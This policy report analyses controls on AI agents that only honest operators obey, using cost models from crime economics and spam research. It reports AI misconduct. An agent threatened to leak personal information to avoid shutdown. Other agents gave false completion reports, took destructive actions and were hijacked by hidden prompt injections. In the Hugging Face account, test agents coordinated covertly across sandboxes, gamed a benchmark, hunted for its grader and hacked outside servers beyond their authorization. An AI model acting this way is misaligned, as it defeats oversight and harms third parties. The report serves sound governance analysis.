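# Controls on AI agents that only honest operators obey

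## What does asymmetric compliance mean for AI agents?

An AI agent is software that runs on an AI model and carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages, buying things or running code. A program that books a flight, pays for it and emails the hotel is an agent, but a chatbot that only suggests the flight is not. Current uses include online shopping, social media, personal finance and travel booking, according to *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Agency is a matter of degree, and *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats it as the extent to which a system acts directly in the world towards long-range goals with little human intervention. An image classifier has hardly any agency, and a language model with access to outside tools has more.

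The operator is the person or organisation that starts an agent and for whom it acts, such as a shopkeeper, a bank, a student or a gang. The model provider is the company that supplies the agent's AI model, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. An operator can instead download an open-weight model, whose files anyone can copy and run without the developer's involvement. The relying party is whoever deals with the agent and must decide whether to trust it, for instance a website, a bank or a private person. The term comes from computer security, where NIST, the US standards agency, uses it for an entity that relies on someone's credentials, typically to process a transaction or grant access.

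Other writers divide the roles differently. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the EU's AI Act distinguishes model providers, system providers (firms that offer a product, often with someone else's model inside it) and deployers, who use a system under their own authority. The Act's "deployer" is close to what this report calls an "operator". Chan and colleagues use "deployer" for the company that runs an agent and serves it to users. In their scheme, a shop that subscribes to a purchasing agent is a user, and the software company is the deployer.

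Asymmetric compliance occurs when honest operators obey a rule and adversaries do not. Adversaries are operators who intend harm or fraud and will evade a rule when they benefit from doing so. Honest operators then carry the compliance burden, which consists of the money and time they spend, the privacy they lose, and the occasions when a relying party wrongly turns away a legitimate agent. Most of the rules that governments and researchers have proposed for operators work only when operators obey them.

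This asymmetry makes compliance rates hard to interpret. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a register of agents, argues that harm falls as the proportion of agents registered rises. That seems right if the unregistered agents resemble the registered ones. But suppose a market has 100,000 agents, fraudsters run 1,000 of them, and every operator registers except the fraudsters. The register then covers 99% of the agents but none of those intended for fraud. The proposal would address this by making registration a condition of economic participation, so that the 1,000 unregistered agents could not trade. That depends on the parties dealing with agents to check registration and refuse those without it, which the 99% figure doesn't measure.

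### Kinds of operator

Careful operators learn the rules, follow them and watch what their agents do. A careless operator means no harm but takes too little care to prevent it. They might leave the default settings unchanged or give the agent a company card with no limit. Current products make carelessness easy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Leon Staufer and colleagues, surveyed 30 deployed agents and found that 21 had no documented default for telling people they are dealing with an AI system. Business platforms generally leave this disclosure to the customer. A firm that doesn't notice this could break a disclosure rule unintentionally.

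Opportunists lead ordinary lives or run ordinary businesses, and cheat when it costs little and they are unlikely to be caught. For example, a restaurant owner might have an agent post fake reviews. Opportunists have a name, a bank account and something to lose, so a modest rise in cost or risk may deter them. Organised criminals budget for evasion. They can buy stolen identities in bulk, and once a trick works, they can use it again the next day.

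States are a harder case because they have staff and money, do not need to profit from any one operation, and do not prosecute themselves. But they do not always choose the tools that are hardest for others to control. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that an attacker, most likely a Chinese state-sponsored group, used agents based on Anthropic's Claude model for cyber-espionage. The group used an American company's model even though a state could presumably have run its own.

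These categories describe how people respond to a rule, and one person can move between them. An opportunist who expects an inspection will behave much like a careful operator. A careless operator may need only a reminder or a better default setting, neither of which would hinder a criminal.

### Agents that act against their operators

An honest operator's agent can also do things the operator never wanted. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an Anthropic test in which Claude ran an office vending machine. The agent sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's offices lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. In another Anthropic experiment, set in a simulated company, an agent found emails showing that the company's leaders planned to shut it down. It threatened to reveal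 personal information unless they cancelled the plan.

*Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 collection of eleven case studies by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, describes cases in which agents obeyed people who did not own them, took destructive actions on the systems they ran on, or reported a task complete when the state of the system contradicted the report. Roll Call reported in *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) that by October 2026, AI firms had disclosed multiple instances in which their own frontier models hacked systems, including government websites.

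Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, analyzes this using the economics and law of people who act for others. An agent may know things its principal does not, has discretion, and may not be loyal. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, but Kolt argues that these might not work on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret and acts at unprecedented speed and scale.

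For compliance, though, a misbehaving agent is in one respect the easier problem, because its operator is not hiding. A rule that helps a relying party find the operator quickly, or helps the operator notice and stop the agent, can work here because both parties want it to.

Hijacking is harder to deal with, because the operator of a hijacked agent may have obeyed every rule, and the adversary then acts through a compliant agent. Gardhouse and colleagues report that attackers hid instructions on a website, which led Google's Antigravity agent to steal its user's credentials and code.

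### Five controls

Disclosure rules require operators to have their agents identify themselves as AI agents to the people and websites they deal with and, in stricter versions, say whom they act for. The EU's AI Act contains one version. On its own, such a statement is an unverified self-declaration.

Registration rules require an operator to enter each agent in a register under the name of a responsible person or company. The more ambitious proposals also put duties on those who deal with agents. *How to Count AIs* (2026), by Yonathan Arbel and colleagues, proposes that agents present credentials when they take economically significant actions and that businesses verify those credentials, much as banks verify customers. A verified credential, unlike a self-declaration, is a statement that a third party has checked and cryptographically signed. The paper also suggests that unregistered agents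 might lose access to legitimate financial infrastructure. The AI AGENT Act, a US bill, would create a federal registry of trusted agents.

Watermarking rules require model providers to mark the text, images or audio their models produce with a signal that software can later detect. Only three of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* supported watermarks on generated media. Much of what an agent does, such as placing an order, produces no media to mark, so Chan and colleagues treat watermarks as one kind of agent identifier. For a request to a website, the identifier could be a line in the request's header.

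Operator liability requires an operator to compensate victims or face punishment when its agent does harm. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. According to Roll Call, the plan as Hawley announced it would hold AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

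Identity checks by suppliers, usually called know your customer (KYC) checks, require companies that sell access to models, computing power or payments to establish who their customers are before serving them. These checks affect how well the other four controls work, because a disclosure, a register entry, a watermark traceable to an account, or a lawsuit is of little use if it leads to a false name. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that model providers have far more leverage over misuse than deployers, since providers decide when to release a capability and who gets it.

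### A shop and a fraud group

Suppose a bicycle shop with three employees uses one agent to compare wholesalers' prices and reorder parts. A fraud group runs 1,000 agents that pose as people online, win victims' trust by message and steer payments into accounts the group controls. The same rules apply to both.

| Control | What the shop does | What the fraud group does |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Adds a line to each message and order that names the agent and the shop | Leaves the line out and makes its agents look like people using a browser |
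| Registration | Files its details, pays the fee, renews every year | Registers nothing where nobody checks; elsewhere buys or steals credentials, or hijacks registered agents such as the shop's |
| Watermarking | Nothing; the mark comes with the model it rents | Strips the mark, or runs an open-weight model that adds none |
| Operator liability | Sets a spending limit, buys insurance, pays when the agent does damage | Hides its name and keeps its money where courts cannot reach it |
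| Identity checks by suppliers | Sends in company documents and waits for approval | Opens accounts through front companies or in strangers' names, or runs a model on its own machines |

The group's moves are assumptions, but plausible ones. Chan and colleagues warn that adversarial users may easily remove watermarks, that a malicious actor could build and run an agent independently to avoid detection, and that agents might pass as human with fake or stolen identity documents. Some lawful products already look like browsers. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, six of the 30 agents identified themselves to websites much as the Chrome browser does and connected from residential or local IP addresses. Only seven published the stable identifiers and address ranges that would let a website verify them. A wholesaler that tried to block every disguised agent would therefore block some of its own customers.

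Running many agents helps the group under some of these rules and hurts it under others. If a programmer spends 1,000 minutes, about 17 hours, writing software that hides 1,000 agents, that is one minute per agent, while the shop spends an afternoon on paperwork for a single agent. Scale hurts the group when each agent needs something that the group cannot copy, such as its own checked identity or bank account. If a usable stolen credential costs $50, equipping 1,000 agents costs $50,000, and the group pays again for each credential that somebody revokes.

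### Two separate costs

Any control on agents therefore needs two estimates: what it costs those who obey, and what it costs those who do not.

The burden on the shop goes beyond fees. Chan and colleagues point out that if agents act for people across much of life, information about the agents might amount to information about the people. They also worry that services which accept only agents from certified companies would push users towards those companies, even when the certified product suits them badly, as it might for someone who needs an agent in a less widely used language.

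Design can reduce some of this burden. *How to Count AIs* compares its credentials to a payment card. The merchant learns that the card is valid, but the bank withholds the cardholder's name unless a legal process compels disclosure. The article also describes a lighter version that would cover only high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, and would probably exempt a bicycle shop.

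The fraud group's adversary cost is what it must spend or risk to keep operating once the control is in place. The burden on everyone else does not show how large this cost is. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) accepts that binding agents to identities means collecting information about users, but weighs that loss of privacy against the possibility that malicious uses could be harder to address if all agents acted anonymously. The comparison favours binding only if the malicious agents are among those that end up bound to a real name. Otherwise, the shop gives up some privacy without any adversary cost to the fraud group.

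A disclosure line might take the shop a few minutes and place no burden on the group. A strict identity check might delay the shop by two weeks and cost the group $50,000. Whether that loss would stop the group depends on its income. A gang that takes in $5 million a year would hardly notice it, but one that takes in $40,000 would have to stop.

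## Is a rule useless if criminals ignore it?

A common objection to rules on AI agents is that criminals will ignore them. In full, the argument has five steps:

1. Adversaries cause most of the harm that agents do.
2. Adversaries will not comply with a rule on agents.
3. A rule that adversaries ignore does not reduce the harm they do.
4. The rule costs time, money and privacy to everyone who obeys it.
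5. The rule is therefore all cost.

The economist Albert Hirschman called this type of reasoning the futility thesis, the claim that a reform will have no real effect. His book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), about conservative arguments against reforms, also describes the perversity thesis, that a reform will worsen the problem it addresses, and the jeopardy thesis, that it will endanger something people already value.

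Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, observed that futility is a fairly weak reason for inaction, because people mind a pointless measure less than a damaging one. The objection to agent rules therefore depends heavily on the burden of compliance. That burden is real, ranging from a line of text to weeks of delay, but the objection's other premises are more doubtful.

### Harm without an adversary

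In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, though no human had told them to. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a string of text as proof. Some of the tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

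The agents had no authorised way to communicate. Each ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. But the sandboxes shared a server for installing software packages, and one agent found that it could create folders there whose names the others could read. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. An internal research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, powered the rest.

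Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the benchmark's paper and expected a grader to check how they had obtained each flag. They did most of their later hacking to find information about that grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks.

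On 9 July, the agents took over a sandbox belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal's chief technology officer told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the customer had left open an access point through which anyone on the internet could run code. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet. On 11 July, agents uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's servers expose files and then run commands. By 12 July, they had administrator-level access to several clusters of servers. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

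The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was outside the task. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Some refused to take part, but over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in.

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI without payment, though they accepted free use of its models. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long or close to it, and used AI agents that they describe as often unreliable to do most of the reading. Their counts of messages and participants are probably more reliable than their account of motives, which depends on classifications they had little time to check.

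OpenAI was both model provider and operator here. It meant no harm, but its own account shows that it was careless. In late May, staff noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the board. The company also ran the tests without the safeguards on its public products and without its usual monitoring of agents' reasoning. It now estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI has worked on its monitors since the incident and now knows what to look for.

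### Which controls would have helped?

Disclosure might have shortened the search for the operator. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it did not know which model had powered the attack. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after an alert about its own systems, and went public the next day. If every request from OpenAI's test machines had carried the company's name, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI at once. But when an agent works from somebody else's sandbox, its requests don't carry its own machine's label. Hugging Face turned some of the agents away as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server, but the Modal sandbox gave them another route.

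Registration would probably have done little, because OpenAI had no reason to register test agents for use on an internet it was trying to keep them off. The agents broke in through software flaws. Senator Mark Warner cited the break-in when he formally introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July, but according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill concerns agents that consumers would use for tasks like shopping, and it would have them enter platforms through a dedicated interface.

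Identity checks would have led investigators to the owners of the exposed credentials and to Modal's customer, all of whom were victims. Watermarks would have been no use against an attack that consisted mostly of computer commands.

Operator liability fits the case much better. OpenAI is easy to find and has assets, and the prospect of paying for damage gives such a company a reason to turn on monitors it already owns. A direct duty to monitor tests would also give it a reason, and neither measure depends on criminals cooperating. That duty is not among the five controls, but OpenAI could have obeyed it at modest cost.

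The incident also shows how restrictions can burden those who obey them. Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. It first tried commercial models, but the requests contained real attack code, so the models' safety filters blocked them. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face called this an asymmetry, because the filters had stopped the defenders while no usage policy had constrained the attacker. In Hirschman's terms, that complaint is closer to perversity than to futility. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models. At the time, it did not know that OpenAI had switched off the cybersecurity filters on GPT-5.6 Sol for the tests.

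One break-in cannot show what share of all harm comes from adversaries. For some harms, such as scams that impersonate a victim's grandson, the share must be close to 100%, because someone has to want the money. For damage to computer systems, the Hugging Face case is a reason not to assume that criminals are the main problem, and rules that only honest operators obey may prevent a good deal of that damage.

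### People who cheat when it is easy

The second premise overlooks opportunists, such as the restaurant owner with the fake reviews, who may comply if cheating becomes risky enough. Research on crime suggests that the risk of being caught matters more to such people than the size of the penalty. Nagin's review of the evidence, *Deterrence*, narrows the old principle that certain punishment deters better than severe punishment. It concludes that the certainty of apprehension is what deters, which is a different claim because an offender can be caught and still escape punishment. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice's summary of an earlier Nagin review for policymakers, describes the certainty of being caught as "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". A later review from NSI (2024) ranks likelihood first, the speed of punishment second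 and severity last.

A regulator enforcing a ban on fake reviews by agents could catch one offender in 1,000 and impose a $50,000 fine, or catch one in four and impose a $200 fine. The average penalty per offender is $50 either way, but the research predicts that the small, likely fine will deter more restaurant owners. A legislature that wants opportunists to obey should therefore spend money on detection before it raises the maximum fine.

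Heavier penalties also run into a practical limit. Cook and Leitzel (1996), in *Perversity, Futility, Jeopardy*, their economic analysis of arguments against gun control, explain that a government could in theory make up for weak enforcement by scaling up the fine. If an offence does $1,000 of harm and the government catches 1% of offenders, the fine that makes offenders bear the full expected cost is:

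$1,000 ÷ 0.01 = $100,000

Many people would think such a large fine unjust for a $1,000 offence. It also fails when the offender cannot pay it. If the restaurant owner has only $20,000 and a 1% chance of being fined, the expected fine is at most $200, however large a fine the law allows. Prison can add to the threat, but it costs the public money and seems even less fair for a minor offence.

Cook and Leitzel add that the greater effect of certainty seems especially strong among criminals. But police can make capture likely only if they can reach the offender. The same research that gives some hope of deterring a restaurant owner therefore also explains why a gang can carry on in a country that won't arrest it.

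A rule can be worthwhile even if organised criminals ignore it. Suppose that, in one market, careless operators cause $2 million of harm a year, opportunists $3 million and organised criminals $5 million. A rule that halves the harm from careless operators and opportunists, but has no effect on organised criminals, prevents $2.5 million of harm a year. Its benefit exceeds its cost if honest operators spend less than that on compliance.

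### Effects on criminals who do not comply

A rule can affect even organised criminals who disobey it. Cook and Leitzel made this point about guns in a 1995 working paper, answering the standard argument that regulations can't affect criminals' access to guns because they cover only the formal market and criminals buy informally. They replied that the two markets can be linked. For example, criminals may never pay a tax on new guns, but the tax can raise the price of used guns by making new ones more expensive. Something similar could happen if criminals rely on stolen agent credentials and a rule makes genuine ones harder to obtain.

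There are three more direct ways in which a rule can hurt people who ignore it.

A rule that criminals ignore can still help prosecutors, because a breach of it may be easier to prove than the underlying crime. Fraud cases generally require evidence that the defendant deceived somebody on purpose. To prove that an operator ran an unregistered agent, a prosecutor might need only a record of what the agent did, evidence of who ran it and a search of the register. American gun law already works this way. As Cook and Leitzel note, federal law bars felons from possessing guns, so police who find a felon with one can bring a charge without proving that the person planned a robbery.

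The AI AGENT Act would create civil penalties with some of the same advantages. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could deregister providers that broke their duties, and that violations could bring penalties for each affected user. At a hypothetical $100 per user, a provider whose agent had served 40,000 people would owe $4 million.

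None of this helps until investigators have identified a person or company within reach of a court. The penalty must also exceed what the offender earns from breaking the rule, or offenders can treat it as a business expense. An offence that is easy to prove against a gang also catches a bicycle shop that forgot to renew its registration, so legislators would need to allow a warning or grace period for harmless lapses, or prosecutors would have to show restraint.

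A rule that criminals ignore can still restrict them if others use it to decide whom to deal with. If a bank complies by accepting only registered agents, a fraud group can't move money there until it obtains a credential. The bank doesn't need to catch the group or prove anything about it.

For this to work, the bank must be able to check compliance before the transaction, and the check must cost much less than the loss it prevents. Enough honest agents must carry credentials for the bank to afford to refuse the rest. There must also be no easier way in. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the AI AGENT Act does not address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user on a website. If the bank guards its agent interface but leaves its ordinary website open to such agents, the fraud group will use the website. The Hugging Face attackers had working credentials from real accounts,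 so failing to open new accounts did not keep them out.

When honest agents identify themselves, investigators have less traffic to search. Suppose a marketplace receives 1,000,000 visits from agents each day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its staff can inspect 10,000. If honest agents show credentials that fraudsters cannot get, staff can skip those visits and inspect a random sample of the rest.

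| Honest visits with a credential | Visits left to search | Frauds found in 10,000 inspections |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| 50% | 500,500 | 20 |
| 95% | 50,950 | 196 |
| 99% | 10,990 | 910 |

The fraudsters behave the same way in every row. Most of the benefit comes only once nearly all honest operators comply, so a voluntary scheme with 50% participation would provide much less than half the full benefit.

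The benefit also depends on keeping fraudsters from getting credentials. In the row with 95% participation, if fraudsters bought credentials for 900 of their 1,000 visits, staff would find about 20 frauds instead of 196 and would never inspect the 900 visits with credentials. If fraudsters got credentials for 980 visits, staff would find only about four frauds, fewer than the ten they would find by inspecting visits at random without a credential system. A marketplace would be wise to inspect some credentialed visits too.

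Better search tools make it less useful to reduce the number of visits that need inspection. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems by using a language model to sort through security records, and it used AI to analyze the attack in hours rather than the usual days. A marketplace that could inspect all 1,000,000 visits cheaply and accurately would gain nothing from having fewer to inspect.

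### Where the argument holds

The futility argument is strong when a rule relies on self-declaration, nobody checks the declarations, and the rule targets people determined to deceive. For example, if a law required agents to identify themselves as AI in private messages, none of the fraud group's 1,000 agents posing as people would do so.

Prosecutors gain a new charge, but they still don't know who runs the agents. If they did, they could probably prove the fraud from messages and payments. The victim can't refuse unlabelled messages without also refusing messages from friends and relatives. The rule doesn't narrow the search much for investigators either, because the unlabelled messages include every message written by a human. The rule might even help the group if people come to assume that a human wrote any unlabelled message.

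A disclosure law would still let customers of honest businesses know when they are dealing with software, which may justify it. But it would do almost nothing to stop criminals who ignore it. If a million honest operators each took five minutes to comply, they would spend about 83,000 hours in total, and the criminals would do no extra work.

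## How can adversary costs be measured?

A control stops a fraud group when fraud no longer pays better than anything else its members could do. The economist Gary Becker based a theory of crime on this idea in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), assuming that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. On this view, criminals have much the same motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs.

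For an operation that makes many attempts, a simple version of Becker's rule is that it continues while:

attempts × (chance of success × gain − unit cost) > chance of capture × penalty

The left side is the operation's profit over a year. The gain is what one success brings in, and the unit cost is everything the group spends on one attempt, including the value of its members' time. The right side is the expected penalty.

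Each of the five controls could change a different part of this sum, but only under certain conditions.

| Control | What it could change | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Lowers the chance of success | Targets distrust agents that don't disclose |
| Registration | Raises the unit cost or cuts the number of attempts | Relying parties refuse unregistered agents |
| Watermarking | Lowers the chance of success | The mark survives and somebody checks for it |
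| Operator liability | Raises the penalty | A court can find the operator, who can afford to pay |
| Identity checks by suppliers | Raises the unit cost and the chance of capture | False identities are expensive or leave a trail |

The formula uses only the average penalty, but Becker showed that this is correct only for people who are indifferent to risk. If the certainty of punishment deters offenders more than its severity, as the research on deterrence suggests, his theory implies that they like risk. The formula would then understate the effect of better detection.

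### The fraud group's accounts

Suppose the fraud group's 1,000 agents send 1,000,000 messages a year. One message in 20,000 finds a victim, who loses $2,000, so the average message brings in 10 cents. Each message costs 4 cents to send. The group's annual profit before penalties is:

1,000,000 × ($0.10 − $0.04) = $60,000

If the group has a 1% chance of being caught and would lose $500,000 if it were, its expected penalty is $5,000 and it carries on. Several changes could reduce its profit or raise its risk.

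| Change | Profit before penalties | Expected penalty | Does the group continue? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | $60,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| Public warnings halve the chance of success | $10,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| Each agent needs a $50 credential | $10,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| Each agent needs a second $50 credential after six months | −$40,000 | $5,000 | No |
| The chance of capture rises to 10% | $60,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
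| A $50 credential and a 10% chance of capture | $10,000 | $50,000 | No |

Halving the chance of success removes five-sixths of the profit, because the group still pays to send every message. The credential and the higher risk of capture stop the group only in combination, so a regulator that tested them one at a time might wrongly discard both.

Real groups can also scale back instead of stopping. If messages become more expensive, a group might write only to the most likely victims, which would reduce the harm even though the group kept operating.

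### One identity or a thousand

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a Microsoft paper on the economics of online attacks, explains why the same fee affects attackers so differently. It separates scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim. Targeted attackers reach far fewer people, so they need victims who are worth more than average.

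Imagine a criminal who uses one agent to send false invoices to finance directors. The criminal makes 20 attempts a year and spends $500 on research for each. One attempt in 20 succeeds and brings in $100,000:

20 × ($5,000 − $500) = $90,000

A $50 credential takes 83% of the fraud group's profit but less than 0.1% of the invoice fraudster's. With the same $5,000 expected penalty, the invoice fraudster would carry on until the credential cost $85,000. The bicycle shop also needs only one credential, so any fee high enough to stop the fraudster would stop the shop first. A finance department would do more to stop the fraudster by phoning suppliers before it pays a new account, because this lowers the fraud's chance of success.

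### Counting the honest side

The burden on honest operators has two parts:

honest operators × burden on each + wrongful refusals × cost of each

The second part is easy to forget. Becker made a similar point about criminal law in a later lecture, where he said the state should consider how likely it is to punish innocent people.

Suppose a credential costs each of 1,000,000 honest operators $20 in fees and time, and relying parties wrongly turn away 10,000 agents at a cost of $300 each. The total burden is $20 million plus $3 million, or $23 million. Suppose also that 500 fraud groups each take $100,000 a year from victims, and that the credential stops 400 of them, preventing $40 million of harm a year.

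A control should be judged by how much harm it prevents relative to the burden it puts on honest operators. Here that is $40 million ÷ $23 million, or about $1.70 of harm prevented for each dollar of burden. Becker's measure of social loss also included the public cost of catching and punishing offenders, which should be added to the burden when a government has to enforce the rule. Lost privacy should be added too, though any dollar figure for it will be rough.

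The total harm a rule prevents matters as well as the ratio of that harm to the rule's cost. A rule that costs honest operators $10,000 and prevents $50,000 of harm has a better ratio than the credential, but it does little about a $50 million problem.

### Displacement and chokepoints

The $40 million counts as harm prevented only if the 400 groups' victims are better off. If half of the harm moves elsewhere, the credential prevents $20 million of harm, which is less than its $23 million burden.

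*Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019) lists the forms displacement can take. Crime can move to another place, time, method, type of offence or target, and new offenders can replace the old ones. A fraud group shut out of one marketplace might try a smaller one, or switch from fake shops to extortion.

Displacement is common enough to check for but far from inevitable. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder or riskier to commit. It found that displacement was the exception and, when it occurred, was usually smaller than the project's gains. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, the review found displacement in 26% of the instances where evaluators looked for it, and the opposite,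 a fall in crime beyond the project's target, in 27%. These figures may be too optimistic for AI agents, since a burglar has to travel to a new neighbourhood while a fraud group can change websites in minutes.

A control can cost an adversary no more than the cheapest way around it. If a genuine credential costs $50 but a stolen one that works equally well costs $10, the control costs a fraud group $10 per agent.

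A chokepoint is a service that many adversaries need and cannot cheaply replace. *Framing dependencies introduced by underground commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015) argues that online crime has many chokepoints. It divides the black market into profit centres, which take money from victims, and support centres, which sell things such as stolen passwords to other criminals. A gang that buys its tools from specialists depends on those specialists staying in business.

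Some apparent chokepoints can be replaced. In 2017, PayPal closed accounts belonging to booters, websites that rent out attacks meant to knock other sites or home internet connections offline. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) recount in *Assessing the Aftermath* that the booters' revenue fell significantly and that they then switched to cryptocurrency.

### Charging for email in computing time

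In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that an email sender's computer solve a puzzle for each message, and that the recipient's computer reject messages without a solution. In hashcash, the best-known version, the sender's computer tries numbers until a mathematical function of the number, the recipient's address and the time produces a result that starts with enough zeros. Finding such a number takes many tries, but the recipient's computer can check it in one step. An ordinary person would hardly notice the delay, but a spammer wouldn't have enough computing time to send millions of messages.

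Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard a proof-of-work puzzle would have to be to deter spammers. They first assumed that spammers buy their own computers. A $500 machine that lasts 1,000 days costs 50 cents a day, and electricity and an internet connection cost another 50 cents. A spammer with 100 machines who wants a profit of $100 a day needs each machine to bring in $2 a day.

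Spammers at the time charged advertisers about 0.005 cents per message, but they had once charged as much as 0.1 cents. Laurie and Clayton thought that the old price could return. About 0.003% of spam messages led to a sale, so an advertiser paying 0.1 cents per message would spend about $33 per sale, and a mortgage lead was worth $50. At that price, a machine earns $2 by sending 2,000 messages. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the puzzle must take at least:

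86,400 ÷ 2,000 = 43.2 seconds

Limiting the fast machines spammers would buy to 2,000 emails a day would have limited the slowest computers to about 500, because even the fairest puzzles then available ran four times faster on the best computers than on the worst. That was only about eight times the 60 or so legitimate emails the average computer sent each day, not counting mailing lists.

Laurie and Clayton then assumed, more realistically, that spammers use other people's computers, which they have infected with viruses. The owners pay for the machines and electricity, so a puzzle barely raises the spammer's cost per message, but it can still limit how many messages the spammer sends. The world's users received about 25 billion legitimate emails a day, so cutting spam to 1% of that number would mean limiting spammers to 250 million messages a day. With a million infected computers, each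 could send only 250 messages a day, so the puzzle would have to take about 346 seconds.

To measure the burden on honest users, they examined one weekday's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The limit based on infected computers would have stopped 1.56% of customers from sending all their usual email, and the limit based on bought machines would have stopped 0.62%. If the world's 578 million email users resembled those customers, that would be roughly 9 million or 3.6 million people. Hourly limits would have inconvenienced more customers, 5% or 13% depending on the limit, because many people switch on a computer just before they write, while spammers can solve puzzles all night.

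Adam Back, who invented hashcash, objected that the calculation ignored schemes that require proof of work only for a first message to a stranger. Laurie replied in *Proof-of-work analysis* (2004) that he and Clayton had wanted to test the pure version, and that other approaches might change the sums but "introduce lots of complications".

*Proof of Work can Work* (Liu and Camp, 2006) accepts that requiring the same amount of computation from every sender fails, and proposes basing the amount on the sender's record. In the simpler of its two schemes, a new sender must compute for 350 seconds for each of the first 14 emails. If a spam filter flags none of them, the requirement drops to 10 seconds per email. One flagged email raises it back to 350 seconds for the next 14.

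One simulation used a filter that flags 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate email. Each message took spammers an average of 349 seconds of computing time and honest senders 52 seconds. At those rates, an honest sender's computer could send about 1,660 emails a day, and an infected computer could send about 250 spam messages. The honest average is well above 10 seconds because there is a 13% chance that the filter has wrongly flagged at least one of the sender's last 14 emails.

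The scheme depends much more on avoiding false alarms than on catching spam. By the same arithmetic, a filter that caught only 20% of spam would still make spammers spend about 335 seconds on average, since they would rarely send 14 messages in a row without a flag. But if the filter wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate email instead of 1%, honest senders would spend about 184 seconds. These figures assume that flags are independent. A spammer who found wording that the filter missed could send it repeatedly and spend only the shorter time on each message.

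The filter alone also accounts for much of the reduction in spam. Laurie and Clayton estimated that the average user received 80 spam messages a day, and a filter that caught 99% would let through fewer than one. The puzzle makes the filter's mistakes less harmful, because a wrongly flagged sender uses about 80 extra minutes of computing time over the next 14 emails instead of losing messages.

Liu and Camp showed in a simulation that a price tied to reputation can increase the harm prevented relative to the burden on honest users. They did not show that email providers could run such a system. When someone on a network operators' mailing list suggested a similar charge, John Levine (2025) replied that the 1992 idea was clever but "doesn't work in practice".

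A registry of agents could copy Liu and Camp by asking for a large deposit from new operators and refunding most of it after a clean year. Fraudsters would then have a reason to hijack agents with good records, and honest newcomers would pay the most.

### What prices show

Outsiders rarely see an adversary's financial records, but they can see what black markets charge. Thomas, Latskiv and colleagues (2014), in *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts*, bought 4,695 Google accounts that sellers had verified with a phone number. Prices fell by 30% to 40% during the ten-month study, which exposed a weakness in phone verification: sellers were using free internet phone services to avoid the cost of real numbers. Prices stopped falling when Google penalised verifications from the phone carriers that sellers abused most.

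Even a large increase in the price of accounts can add little to an adversary's costs. According to slides by Thomas and colleagues, phone-verified accounts cost 10 to 100 times as much as others. But Google (2015) reported that 1,000 Google accounts cost only about $170, which is less than 0.02 cents per message when spread over the fraud group's million messages.

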